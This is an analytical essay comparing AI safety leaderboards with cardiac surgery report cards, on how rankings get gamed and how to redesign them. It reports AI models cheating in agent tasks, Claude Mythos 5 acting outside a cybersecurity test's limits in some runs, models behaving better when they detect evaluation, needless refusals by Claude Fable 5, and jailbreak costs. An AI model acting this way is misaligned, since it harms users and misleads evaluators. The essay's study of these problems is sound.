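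On average, models helped with 28.8% of requests at least once in five runs, and M3.1 Flash did so with 68.3%. Five chances to help will produce more help than one even if a model's resistance never changes, and nobody argued with the agents between runs, so these figures don't establish IT之家's interpretation that repeated asking wears a model down. If M3.1 Flash had the same 44.2% chance of helping in every run, it would have helped at least once with about 95% of the requests. The actual figure is much lower because the model nearly always helps with some requests and nearly always refuses others. Its developer could therefore find many of the model's weaknesses by looking at which requests it helped with.

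Arena calls this ranking a preview and plans to test commercial models the same way. Until it does, the list can't show whether ChatGPT or Claude is safer than the open-weight models on it.

### Testing safeguards against attack

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, ranks models by how much it would cost an attacker to defeat their safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests of four models on requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a reusable method that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

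These figures assume an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's software. An expert could probably find more ways past the safeguards, so the four prices are better evidence of how the models rank than of what an attack would truly cost. The top two models can't be ranked against each other, because neither broke. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard for safeguards, based on defences that at least one developer already uses.

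Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 78 models and 17 benchmarks, and reports the results of each test separately. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded against Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time and against GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time. In ordinary tasks, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. A customer who worries about cheating agents can look up that figure without relying on someone else's weighting of the tests.

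Open-weight models tend to do worse in these comparisons. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that they fared worst as agents. Petrova and Burden found that closed models scored 0.65 points higher on their five-point scale. But individual models vary widely, and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B had a higher pass rate than Grok 4.1 and both of Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

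### When caution goes too far

A developer can gain on a ranking that uses only harmful requests if its model refuses too much, just as New York's surgeons could gain by refusing patients. IT之家's account of Arena's agent safety ranking mentions no harmless requests, so Inkling 2 Small's low rate might reflect good judgement or a general reluctance to act. FAR.AI's prices also don't measure how many legitimate questions a safeguard blocks.

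Claude Fable 5 shows that this can matter. It is one of the two models that FAR.AI could not break, but its safeguards also blocked many of the science questions in Vals AI's test. FAR.AI's ranking can't have caused that blocking, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 with its safeguards the month before. But a developer that wanted to match Fable 5 on FAR.AI's list could copy the needless refusals along with the useful ones without lowering its rank.

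Researchers have known how to test for needless refusals for years. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes 450 prompts, pairing harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar ones that are dangerous. The lab has results for 81 models and marks the test as saturated, meaning scores are now too close to the maximum to separate the best models. Developers can evidently teach a model to tell familiar examples apart. Artificial Analysis uses the same principle, but its harmless requests cover only the subjects in its index, so a model that began refusing harmless requests about tax or medication would keep its score.

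Users and customers also limit how cautious a developer can make its model. If a developer tries to raise its safety ranking by making the model refuse too often, the model will lose votes on Arena's text leaderboard. The two rankings together therefore penalise both too much caution and too little, even if each alone penalises only one.

### Models that recognise a test

A safety score is useful only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Ability tests have less of a problem with this, because a model can't solve a hard equation just by noticing that it is in an exam. Safety tests have to establish whether a model will misbehave, not only whether it can, and UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes such tests as still nascent. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body.)

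Suppose one model misbehaves in 10% of real jobs but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Its measured rate is 0.2 × 10%, or 2%. A second model misbehaves 4% of the time whether or not it recognises a test. The second model is much safer in use, but the first would rank higher.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the limits of a 2026 AISI cybersecurity test in nine of 43 runs, and that some of these actions affected real people and organisations. Newer models later behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models detected that they were being evaluated. Both organisations had investigated the incident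 in detail, whereas someone who sees only a published score has far less evidence for judging why a model behaved well.

Arena gives this problem as a reason for its Alignment Index. It argued in its funding announcement, quoted by IT之家, that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects the test, and that the world needs a neutral party to check behaviour in real use. Arena's neutrality is questionable because it sells evaluations to developers it ranks, but its argument for using real sessions is sound. An agent fixing a real user's spreadsheet has little reason to suspect a test. The agent safety ranking loses some of this advantage because, although its requests came from real users, an agent might notice that it has no internet connection and that nobody replies.

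### Training on the questions

A developer can also train a model on a safety test's questions, either deliberately or because the questions were in text collected from the web. The model then learns to refuse those requests but may still answer similar ones. Four of the five evaluations in the Artificial Analysis index are public, which lets outsiders check the questions but also lets developers train on them. Gray Swan keeps its questions private to prevent this.

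Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* marks another public test, a set of 400 harmful requests, as saturated too. Models may have become better at refusing such requests, or they may have learned these 400. Testing them on unpublished requests of the same difficulty would help to tell which. If a model refused 98% of the public requests but only 85% of the unpublished ones, the gap would suggest that it had learned the test. Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge passed this check, but developers will have more reason to train on safety questions if customers begin to choose models by their safety scores.

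### When a safety score measures ability

More able models often do better on safety tests without any extra work on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked general ability. One was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats falsehoods. A model that knows more tends to repeat fewer of them. The paper uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains in ability as progress in safety.

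Suppose that, across many models, a model's safety score is typically 40 plus half its ability score. A developer whose ability score rises from 60 to 80 can expect its safety score to rise from 70 to 80, and could announce a ten-point improvement in safety without doing any safety work. A rival that also scores 80 for ability but 84 for safety has done four points better than expected. New York similarly compares the number of deaths among a surgeon's patients with the number its formula predicts. Artificial Analysis plots its Safety Index against its index of general ability, so readers can make a rough version of this comparison.

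Users benefit when a more capable model makes fewer false statements, whatever the cause. But if more capable models score better on a safety test, ranking models by that test may give developers no additional reason to work on safety, since they already want more capable models. Greater capability can also make the remaining failures more dangerous.

Scores on some safety tests do not rise with general ability. As Petrova and Burden report, Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tended to do worse on MACHIAVELLI, which tests for power-seeking and unethical conduct in text-based games, and a later study found that honesty on MASK was unrelated to general ability.

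In their own study, from February 2026, Petrova and Burden tested models on scenarios covering 37 behaviours. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others. The main exception was self-preservation, where models with higher scores tended to score lower overall. A single factor behind so many behaviours could be good safety training or, again, ability.

The results contain some evidence for each explanation. Newer models generally beat older ones from the same developer. GPT-5.2 scored 4.53 and GPT-4o 3.69, while Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 4.00 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 3.66. Developers had improved both ability and safety training between these releases, so either could explain the pattern. But Mistral Large 3 came last with 2.92, below the much smaller Mistral Small 3.2 at 3.05, and GPT-5 Mini beat Gemini 3.0 Pro. Ability alone would not produce that order, so the ranking probably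 measures something about how developers train their models.

The judge in that study was Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude models took first, second and fourth place. Petrova and Burden checked for favouritism and found it negligible. In a sample of 50 scenarios, the judge's marks agreed closely with those of human raters (a correlation of 0.84), though the judge and the raters often gave different reasons for a low mark.

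### Whether developers respond

It is too early to know how developers will respond to the newest rankings. Artificial Analysis and Arena published theirs in the first three days of December 2026, and developers have not had time to train and release new models in response. FAR.AI's ranking dates from July, and xAI and Google have released newer models since. Testing those models with the same software would show whether the weakest safeguards have improved, but not whether the ranking was the reason, because both companies also had customers and governments to satisfy.

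The same difficulty applies to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies instead of individual models and highlights the companies' progress. A company that publishes a new safety policy between two editions may have wanted a better grade, or may have planned the policy anyway.

Developers so far give safety scores less prominence than other results. In *The missing column*, the commentator fargento points out that the tables companies publish with a new model leave out alignment scores. One explanation the essay offers is that the scores look bad, and that the first company to publish them would suffer while its competitors stayed quiet. xAI's launch of Grok 4.1 fits this description, since xAI reported the worse figures for sycophancy and dishonesty in a separate document from the announcement.

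A developer can't keep a model's safety out of public view by staying quiet if an outside group ranks it. Rankings may have the strongest effect at the bottom of the list, as they seem to have had among New York's hospitals. Business customers may avoid a model that an attacker can break for $58, but not pay more for one that costs $14,000 to break than for one that costs $5,000 to break.

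## What happened when medical report cards were redesigned

Doctors complained from the start that accepting very sick patients hurt their scores on the report cards, and several American states changed their rules in response. Some left the riskiest patients out of the count or adjusted for them better, and some changed whose results they published. In northern New England, surgeons tried keeping the results private.

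### Leaving shock patients out

In 2006 New York stopped counting some heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock when it calculated death rates after PCI. *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York* (Bangalore, Guo and colleagues, 2016) reports that this began as a trial and became permanent in 2008. The exclusion applies only to refractory shock, which persists despite treatment. Healio (2017) reported that some doctors wanted the state to leave out patients with milder shock as well.

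Cardiologists responded quickly. Shahian and colleagues report that the number of patients in refractory shock who had PCI in New York rose from 83 in 2005 to an average of 139 a year over the next three years. Cardiologists were probably treating people they would once have declined, because the death rate among the excluded patients also rose, from 34% to 45–50%. If hospitals had produced the increase by relabelling milder cases to keep them out of the published rate, that death rate should have fallen.

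McCabe and colleagues (2016) counted everyone admitted with a heart attack and shock, treated or not, to find out how many still went without PCI. NEJM Journal Watch gives the total as 45,977, a quarter of them in New York and the rest in four states that had no such exclusion or did not report at all. In New York, the share who had PCI rose from 30.5% in 2002–2005 to 39.7% in 2006–2012. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate rose 28% in New York and 9% in the other states, but New York's rate remained lower throughout (Healio, *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI*, 2016).

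The share of New York's shock patients who died in hospital fell from 47.1% to 35.5%. The adjusted risk of death fell by 24%, compared with 9% elsewhere, and Shahian and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra PCI saved lives. About nine more patients in every 100 had PCI, but nearly 12 fewer died, so the extra procedures can't have been the only cause. Other improvements in care probably helped, and hospitals may also have begun to record milder cases as shock.

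Bangalore and colleagues found a less favourable result when they matched patients in New York with similar patients in Michigan, which did not publish PCI results. The table shows the percentage of shock patients who had PCI.

| | 2002–2005 (shock counted) | 2006–2007 (trial exclusion) | 2008–2011 (permanent exclusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 31.1% | 39.8% | 40.7% |
| Michigan | 41.2% | 52.6% | 57.8% |
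| Gap | 10.1 points | 12.8 points | 17.1 points |

PCI for shock also became more common in Michigan, where reporting did not change, so New York's increase might have happened anyway. Bangalore and colleagues found similar results when they compared New York with New Jersey or California. Their matched sample had only 2,126 patients, too few to establish that the gap widened. McCabe's much larger study is better evidence on that point and suggests the exclusion had some effect. In both studies, New York did not catch up.

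In 2010 New York also stopped counting certain patients who were in a coma after their hearts had stopped, but this exclusion seems to have had no effect. *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York* (Strom, McCabe and Waldo, 2017) covered 26,379 patients who had a heart attack and cardiac arrest in New York and several other states. Patients in New York were 0.79 times as likely as the others to have PCI before the change and 0.82 times as likely after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trend in deaths did not clearly differ between New York and the other states either. One possible reason is that the exclusion required documented brain damage, and a cardiologist who must decide within minutes can't know whether a patient will qualify.

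Excluding patients also makes the published figures less informative. Among New York's PCI patients in 2011 who had no shock, unstable circulation or very recent heart attack, only 0.65% died. A cardiologist who treats 200 such patients would expect about one death, which is too few to distinguish good doctors from poor ones. The public also can no longer see what happened to the excluded patients, who are the most likely to die.

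### Massachusetts's rules for the riskiest patients

Massachusetts tried both adjusting for its riskiest PCI patients and excluding them. The share of PCI patients who were in shock fell from 2.28% in 2003, when reporting began, to 1.29% in 2005. Late that year the state added a "compassionate use" category to its formula. It covered patients who arrived in a coma, needed a machine to support their circulation during the procedure, or were still receiving CPR just before it began.

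Over the next two years, only 96 of 5,588 patients with shock or a severe heart attack met this definition, but 70% of them died, compared with 4.5% of the others. Those 96 patients accounted for more than a fifth of the deaths in the group.

Even a few such patients could distort a hospital's results. Suppose a hospital with five expected deaths and five actual deaths accepts three more patients, all compassionate-use cases, and two of them die. Its ratio of observed to expected deaths rises to 1.22 if the formula assigns each of the three a 25% risk of death, but stays close to 1 if it uses their true risk of 70%.

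By 2007 the share of PCI patients in shock had risen again to 1.7%. Cardiologists may have become more willing to treat these patients, but this is a before-and-after comparison in one state, and the share might have risen without the redesign.

In 2009 Massachusetts added an "exceptional risk" category and removed patients who qualified for it from the results. To qualify, a patient had to have an extreme risk that the formula didn't cover, and PCI had to be the best or only chance of improving survival. Hospitals submitted 26 patients that year, and a committee of experts accepted seven. Five years later it accepted 18% of those submitted. Some hospitals may have been trying to hide deaths and others may have misunderstood the rule, but without the committee's review, most of the patients removed from the results would have been ineligible. The committee accepted too few cases for the rule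 to have had much effect on who received treatment across the state.

Massachusetts also publishes separate results for patients with shock or a severe heart attack. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Adult Percutaneous Coronary Intervention FY14 Annual Report* (2016) lists 129 deaths among 2,562 admissions in this group (5.04%) and 40 among 9,877 other admissions (0.40%). Reporting the sickest patients separately, rather than excluding them, keeps their results public, but it makes each group smaller. The 40 deaths were spread over 23 hospitals, fewer than two each on average, so chance dominates any comparison between those hospitals.

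A more radical proposal is to publish results for everyone who has a heart attack, whether or not they receive PCI. A hospital could then no longer improve its figures by denying the procedure to a patient it might save. Shahian and colleagues consider this feasible for heart attacks, but harder for conditions with many possible treatments and poor data on untreated patients.

### Why doctors distrusted formulas that worked

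Large studies suggest that modern formulas already protect most hospitals that accept very sick patients. Englum and colleagues examined 494,955 bypass operations at 1,002 American hospitals from 2008 to 2010, using the national database of the Society of Thoracic Surgeons. They divided the hospitals into five groups by how sick their patients were. Deaths were close to the number expected in four of the groups, and 20% lower than expected in the group with the sickest patients.

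Englum and colleagues then simulated the "nightmare year" that surgeons fear most by counting each hospital's highest-risk patients from three years as if they had all come in one. The results were much the same. Sherwood and colleagues ran a similar test on PCI at 1,168 hospitals, and the formula did not mark more hospitals as having unusual death rates in the simulated bad year.

Doctors still had reason for doubt because these tests used hospitals' results. Errors that cancel out across a hospital's hundreds of patients can still make a surgeon with few cases look worse.

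New York's experience suggests that doctors' confidence in the formula mattered more than the formula itself. Before the state excluded shock patients, Hannan had tried to show cardiologists that counting these patients did not hurt their results. Hospitals and doctors often had better adjusted results for shock cases than for others. In a later study, he recalculated the rates with all shock patients included and again with none. Both sets of rates correlated closely with the published ones (at least 0.92), although 10–15% of the cardiologists marked as unusual under one rule were not marked under another. The exclusion removed only 0.25% of PCI procedures from the reports in its first three years. If it did make cardiologists more willing to treat shock patients, that was probably in large part because it reassured them.

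Improving a formula also has drawbacks, because each added condition means more data to collect and another opportunity for upcoding. Massachusetts's experts were still rejecting 22% of compassionate-use claims in 2014. But this approach keeps patients in the results, and Shahian and colleagues point out that any feature precise enough to justify an exclusion could go into the formula instead.

### Naming hospitals instead of surgeons

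A death has less effect on a hospital's published rate than on a surgeon's, because the hospital treats more patients. New York published hospitals' results a year before surgeons' names came out, so Zhang could examine the two kinds of report separately. She studied 10,282 bypass operations from 1986 to 1993 on patients who arrived through an emergency department after a heart attack and so had little choice of surgeon. She tested whether the riskier patients in each hospital went to surgeons with lower death rates.

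Neither the hospital reports nor the later surgeon reports made a detectable difference across New York State as a whole. But in Manhattan and Brooklyn, where hospitals compete most closely, riskier patients shifted towards better surgeons after the hospital reports. Their surgeons' average death rate fell by 0.2 percentage points relative to that of other patients' surgeons. The shift disappeared once surgeons' own results became public.

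This fits Zhang's argument that personal scores discourage good surgeons from taking hard cases, but the evidence is thin. Zhang found the effect only after looking at several parts of the state, which makes a chance result more likely. The effect was also smaller and less certain when she compared Manhattan only with teaching hospitals elsewhere.

Publishing results by hospital instead of by doctor doesn't remove the pressure to avoid risky patients. Massachusetts's reports on PCI, a procedure to open blocked heart arteries, name hospitals but not doctors, and the state's hospitals still appear to have avoided these patients.

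A hospital's average can also hide a poor surgeon. If four surgeons do the same number of operations, and three have a death rate of 2% while the fourth has 6%, the hospital's rate is an unremarkable 3%. Of the three surgeons with the highest death rates in New York's first surgeon report, two soon stopped performing bypass surgery and the third moved to a hospital that did few operations. A report that covered only hospitals might never have drawn attention to them.

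Massachusetts deals with this by collecting results for each PCI doctor without publishing them. If a committee of experts has serious concerns about a doctor whose patients have a high death rate, the state informs the head of the hospital department and the medical licensing board. Patients have to trust the department head and the board to act.

### Flagging only unusual results

Some reports highlight only hospitals whose death rates differ from the average by more than chance would explain. *Using real-world data to monitor and improve quality of care* (Timmermans, Houterman and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Dutch heart registry does this with a chart called a funnel plot. Each point is a hospital. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths the formula expected, and the vertical axis shows observed deaths as a percentage of that number. Curved lines mark the ranges in which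 95% and 99% of hospitals should fall if they differ only by chance.

The lines form a funnel because chance matters less in larger hospitals. With 10 expected deaths, about 4 to 17 deaths would fall inside the 95% lines. With 40 expected, the range is about 28 to 53. A hospital well inside the lines gains nothing from a slightly lower rate, so it has less reason to turn a patient away. But a small hospital can have a serious problem without attracting attention, since 15 deaths when 10 were expected would still fall inside the lines.

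One more death can matter a great deal to a hospital that is close to being flagged. According to *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, a Massachusetts heart surgery programme had to suspend operations temporarily after the state had flagged it several years in a row. A flag can also be a false alarm. The state's 2014 PCI report identified Boston Medical Center as having unusually high mortality among patients with shock or severe heart attacks, but an independent review of the deaths found no problem with its care.

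Evidence that flags improve care is mixed. New York's high-mortality hospitals improved after the state flagged them, but Campanella and colleagues cite a study of six conditions, including heart attack and stroke, in which Cleveland's flagged hospitals did no better afterwards than others. Neither study compared flags with a full ranking, so neither shows whether flags cause less avoidance.

### Keeping the results private

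In 1987, after the federal government published hospital death rates for Medicare patients, surgeons in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont formed a study group to compare results among themselves. Iribarne, Leavitt and colleagues (2020) report in *The 30-Year Influence of a Regional Consortium on Quality Improvement* that adjusted death rates in the group's first 3,000 or so operations ranged from 2.3% to 5.7% across hospitals and from 2.2% to 9.3% across surgeons.

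In 1990 and 1991 the group began a programme for all 23 heart surgeons in the three states. The surgeons received data on their results, trained in methods of improving care, and visited one another's hospitals to see how other teams worked. Three times a year, each hospital received a report showing results for the region, for that hospital, and for individual surgeons, who were not named.

*A regional intervention to improve the hospital mortality* (1996), the group's own evaluation, followed the next 6,488 bypass operations. There were 74 fewer deaths than expected, a fall of 24%. Iribarne and colleagues found that patients' risk had not changed, so the surgeons had not reduced deaths by choosing healthier people. The average death rate fell further, from 3.4% in 1987–1999 to 1.8% in 2012–2017, even though patients were becoming sicker.

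The fall looks less remarkable beside the one in Massachusetts, which at the time had neither public reports on heart surgery nor a statewide improvement programme. Ghali, Ash and colleagues found in *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* that the death rate after bypass surgery there fell from 4.7% in 1990 to 3.5% in 1992 and 3.3% in 1994. After adjustment, the fall was 35% by 1992 and 42% by 1994, though the adjustment relied on administrative records instead of a clinical register. Much of northern New England's improvement might therefore have happened without the programme. Even if the programme helped, Iribarne and colleagues can't tell which part of it did.

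When results are private, surgeons have little reason to protect their public reputations by refusing patients. But private results also leave patients uninformed. Someone who needed a bypass in Vermont in 1990 could not have learned that some surgeons in the region had four times the death rate of others. The Dutch registry gives hospitals a private view of their own data and also publishes each centre's adjusted death rate.

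### Which changes have the best evidence

New York's shock exclusion has the strongest evidence, because McCabe and colleagues counted untreated patients and compared several states. The size of its effect is still uncertain, and the cardiac arrest exclusion shows that the same approach can fail.

Studies of more than a million procedures support the fairness of modern risk-adjustment formulas, but the evidence that a better formula changes which patients doctors treat comes mainly from Massachusetts's compassionate-use category. Shahian and colleagues still prefer better data and formulas to any other change, because these improvements apply to most kinds of surgery and are harder to game.

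Confidential feedback ranks third. Deaths fell soon after northern New England's programme began, but they fell about as much in Massachusetts, which had no such programme. The case for naming hospitals instead of surgeons is weaker still, since it rests largely on one study that found an effect in one part of New York. Flagging only unusual results is a sound way to avoid reading too much into chance differences, but it ranks last because there is almost no direct evidence that it makes doctors more willing to accept risky patients.

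## Ranking designs that reduce the pressure on developers

After New York stopped counting some patients in shock in its public performance reports, cardiologists there treated more of them. Operators of AI leaderboards can also change their rules. A developer gains from making its model less cautious when w × Δs exceeds c × ΔH, where w is the value of a ranking point, Δs is the number of points gained, ΔH is the added harm, and c is the share of that harm the developer bears. A better design can make each point worth less, reduce the number of points a model gains by being less cautious, or make the developer bear more of the harm.

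### Letting models share a place

Arena uses the scores' margins of error to calculate each model's rank spread, the range of places it could hold:

best place = 1 + number of models whose lowest plausible score is above this model's highest

worst place = 1 + number of other models whose highest plausible score is above this model's lowest

The table shows six of the models that Arena listed on 18 November 2026.

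| Rank | Developer | Score | Votes | Possible places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 21 | Google | 1,487 ± 3 | 132,181 | 13–31 |
| 24 | Moonshot | 1,485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 9–50 |

Any of the top three models could be the best. In 2024, Arena gave statistically tied models the same rank, but since November 2025 it has given each model its own rank and shown ties only in the rank spread. Arena could easily go back to shared ranks. Under that system, Google could not have advertised that it held first place alone.

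Very few votes can decide which model ranks first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, searched 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena for those that most influenced the ranking, removed them and recalculated the scores. Removing two votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In those votes, the second-placed version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

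Bradley–Terry scores give extra weight to unexpected results. A model has a 91% chance of beating one rated 400 points lower, so losing that matchup lowers its score almost twice as much as losing to an equal. A model that refuses a prompt often loses even to a weaker model that answers it, so when scores are close, one justified refusal can affect the ranking more than an ordinary loss.

Huang and colleagues were looking for the worst case, and removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. Their result means that the top two models were practically tied, not that the whole ranking is arbitrary. A shared rank would have made the tie clear to readers. Shared ranks can be fragile too, since they also found rankings based on margins of error in which one model led alone until they removed a few votes.

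The ranking from MT-bench, which used expert judges and 80 carefully written questions, was much steadier. It took removing 92 of its 3,355 votes to change the top-ranked model. The experts and the questions may explain this, but MT-bench compared only six models, and wide gaps in performance between them would also make the ranking steady.

Shared ranks lower the value of a point only if customers and investors pay less for a shared rank than for the separate places it replaces. Suppose each place is worth $400,000, models sit two points apart, and ten of them share a tier 20 points wide. A five-point gain then has a one-in-four chance of moving a model up a tier. If reaching the next tier is worth as much as ten places, or $4 million, the gain is worth $1 million on average, the same as without tiers. Tiers probably do reduce the total value at the top of the table, where much of it comes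 from being able to claim first place alone.

The rule for sharing places also needs care. If Arena ranked each model by its best possible place, Moonshot's model would move up to ninth, while Google's, which has a higher score and 33 times as many votes, would move up only to 13th. A developer could exploit that by replacing its models before they collected many votes. Arena's own definition, under which two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, is too broad. It ties the first and fourth models in the table because both could be third, even though the first model's lowest plausible score is above the fourth's highest.

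Ties based on margins of error also disappear as votes accumulate. With enough votes, Arena could separate two models that are two points apart, although the stronger would win only 50.3% of their battles. A better tier would group models whose differences are too small for users to notice, regardless of how many votes the models have. Arena could adopt such tiers on its own, but journalists and developers could still sort the published scores and announce a winner.

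### Separate rankings and readers' own weights

An overall ranking reflects what its voters ask about. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of the prompts in their Arena data concerned programming and AI. More than 1,000 prompts were only greetings, such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those battles. One question, about how many times the letter *r* appears in "strawberry", came up 205 times with small changes in wording.

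Separate rankings for different uses, such as Arena's occupational ones, make the overall ranking less important. But they also give developers more rankings to compete in, and a hospital may care more about a medical ranking than it did about the overall one. Dividing the leaderboard can therefore increase the pressure to answer medical questions.

Jung and colleagues built a prototype that lets readers choose which kinds of prompt count and how much. Suppose model A scores 1,510 on programming and 1,480 on everything else, while model B scores 1,490 and 1,495. With 30% of the weight on programming, B leads by 4.5 points. A software company that puts 60% on programming would see A lead by 6 points. If readers choose different weights, different models can rank first, so developers have no single top spot to pursue.

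The evidence for this design is slight. Ten people tried the prototype, and the study looked at how they chose a model, so it can't show how developers would respond. Most readers would probably keep the default weights, and a developer could advertise the weights that ranked its own model first. Letting readers set the weights also doesn't remove the penalty for refusing, because the scores for each kind of prompt still rely on the same votes. It would reduce that penalty only if readers could also weight safety results.

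### Correcting the score for refusals

A more direct option is the correction for refusals that Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, suggested when they introduced style control. A simple version would add one term to the style-control formula:

probability that A beats B = sigmoid(Xβ + Zγ + Rδ)

R is 1 if only A refuses, −1 if only B refuses, and 0 otherwise. The regression estimates δ, the average effect of refusing, which would be negative. Suppose a model that refuses wins 10% of its battles against an equally strong model that answers. Then δ is about −2.2, and refusing lowers the model's chance of winning that battle as much as being 380 points weaker would. Because the formula now gives the refusing model a 10% chance of winning, losing nine out of ten of these battles no longer lowers its strength, β.

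Arena could add the term without new statistical methods, since it has already corrected for several other biases in the same way. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that corrects for how long an answer takes to load, as well as its length and formatting. (Scale AI supplies training data to AI developers.)

The correction is flawed because it also removes the penalty for over-refusal. A model that refused a fifth of all harmless questions would lose no points, and a developer could use this to raise its model's score. Suppose a model wins 55% of its battles against equal rivals, except on the hardest tenth of prompts, where it wins 30%. Its overall win rate is 52.5%. If it refuses those prompts, its corrected score reflects only the 55% rate, a gain of about 17 points. That is roughly four times the estimated loss from refusing 2% of prompts under the present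 rules.

Correcting only for refusals that independent raters judge to be warranted would fix this. R would then be 1 when A alone gives a warranted refusal, and needless refusals would lose votes as they do now. By the estimate based on Pasch's data, the correction would restore about one of the four points that a model loses by refusing 2% of prompts. Δs for dropping warranted refusals would be close to zero, so dropping them would be a bad choice for a developer that bore even a small share of the harm.

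The raters would need a written standard and should not see the models' names or the votes. A model with 20,000 votes that refuses 2% of prompts would give them 400 refusals to judge. If three raters each spent two minutes on every refusal, the work would take 40 hours in total, which a company of Arena's size can afford. An AI judge would be cheaper, but Pasch found that AI judges rate ethical refusals more favourably than users do, so it might accept too many refusals as justified.

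Developers should not decide which of their own refusals qualify. When Massachusetts let hospitals propose exceptionally risky patients for exclusion from the death rates, its experts rejected most of the proposals. Developers would also be tempted to claim cases that don't qualify, and they could train a model to describe a needless refusal as a safety measure.

Outsiders could test the correction with LMArena's published ranking code, but they could not easily apply it to the whole leaderboard. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025, but only some of the prompts and answers. A vote alone doesn't show whether an answer was a refusal, so LMArena would have to adopt the correction itself.

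### Keeping harmful prompts out of the vote

A simpler approach is to remove battles with harmful prompts from the popularity ranking and score them in a separate safety test. A model would gain no votes for helping with a dangerous request. Arena already does something similar on its text leaderboard, where since September 2025 it has filtered out mistaken requests for images, which a text-only model can only decline.

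The best medical evidence for this design comes from New York's shock exclusion, after which cardiologists became more willing to take a risk that no longer counted against them. The effect on developers should be the opposite, because the design would remove the ranking benefit of taking a risk and so give them less reason to take it.

The difficulty is choosing the prompts. A filter based only on the prompt will remove some harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as the programmer's question about killing a process. A model could then refuse those without losing votes, so the separate test would have to include harmless requests of the same kind. The filter will also miss dangerous requests that are worded innocently, and a developer could still gain when its model answers them.

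### A safety floor

A safety floor excludes models that miss a minimum safety result from the ranking. It therefore penalizes models that cause harm, which correcting for warranted refusals and removing harmful prompts do not. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is one published example. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes that governments require AI sold to the public sector to meet this standard, but warns that meeting it does not certify a model as secure.

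An operator could instead rank models by a weighted average of approval and safety. The table compares this design with the safety floor for three invented models. The average gives approval 80% of the weight and safety 20%. The floor excludes any model with a safety score below 70 and ranks the rest by approval.

| Model | Approval | Safety | Weighted average | Place by average | Place with a floor |
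|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 80.0 | 1 | None |
| B | 80 | 75 | 79.0 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 76 | 95 | 79.8 | 2 | 2 |

In the average, one point of approval makes up for four points of safety, so model A's popularity offsets the points it loses for harm. If safety had a heavier weight, a model would need more approval to offset the same loss, but a popular enough model could still do it. With a floor, no amount of approval helps a model whose safety score is below 70.

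Above the floor, however, additional safety does not improve a model's rank. Model B beats C despite being much less safe, and C's developer could give up 25 points of safety to try to win more votes. An operator can reduce this problem by excluding models below the floor and ranking the rest by the weighted average, which would put C first and B second.

A minimum standard on its own could also encourage needless refusals, since refusing more makes it easier to pass. The popularity vote helps counter this because users will mark those refusals down. PCI hospitals in Massachusetts responded in a similar way when the state identified them as having high mortality, and began treating lower-risk patients. But New York's high-mortality hospitals probably also improved their care, so a minimum standard may do some good at the bottom of a ranking.

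Developers could also exploit chance by entering several versions of a model. Suppose the floor allows a model to help with at most 5% of 400 dangerous requests. A model with a true rate of 6% has about a 23% chance of passing. If its developer enters five versions with that same rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 73%. An operator would have to limit the number of attempts, or require the winning version to pass again on new questions.

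Arena could set a minimum safety standard through its listing policy. Arena says it already lists only models that are available to the general public, so it could add a safety result as another condition. But it might then have to exclude a customer, which gives it a commercial reason not to. A government that buys AI systems doesn't have that problem and could require the same result without Arena's agreement.

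### Safety results beside the rank, and deductions for incidents

Publishing a safety result next to a model's rank is easier than excluding the model, but it penalizes developers for harm only if customers notice the result and act on it. Scale AI's FORTRESS leaderboard uses this layout, ranking models by how readily they produce harmful content and showing their over-refusal rates in brackets. A popularity ranking could show safety results the same way.

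New York's report cards had little lasting effect on where patients went, which is a reason to expect little from this. Business customers may read more carefully than patients, but a developer could still announce its rank and leave out the number beside it.

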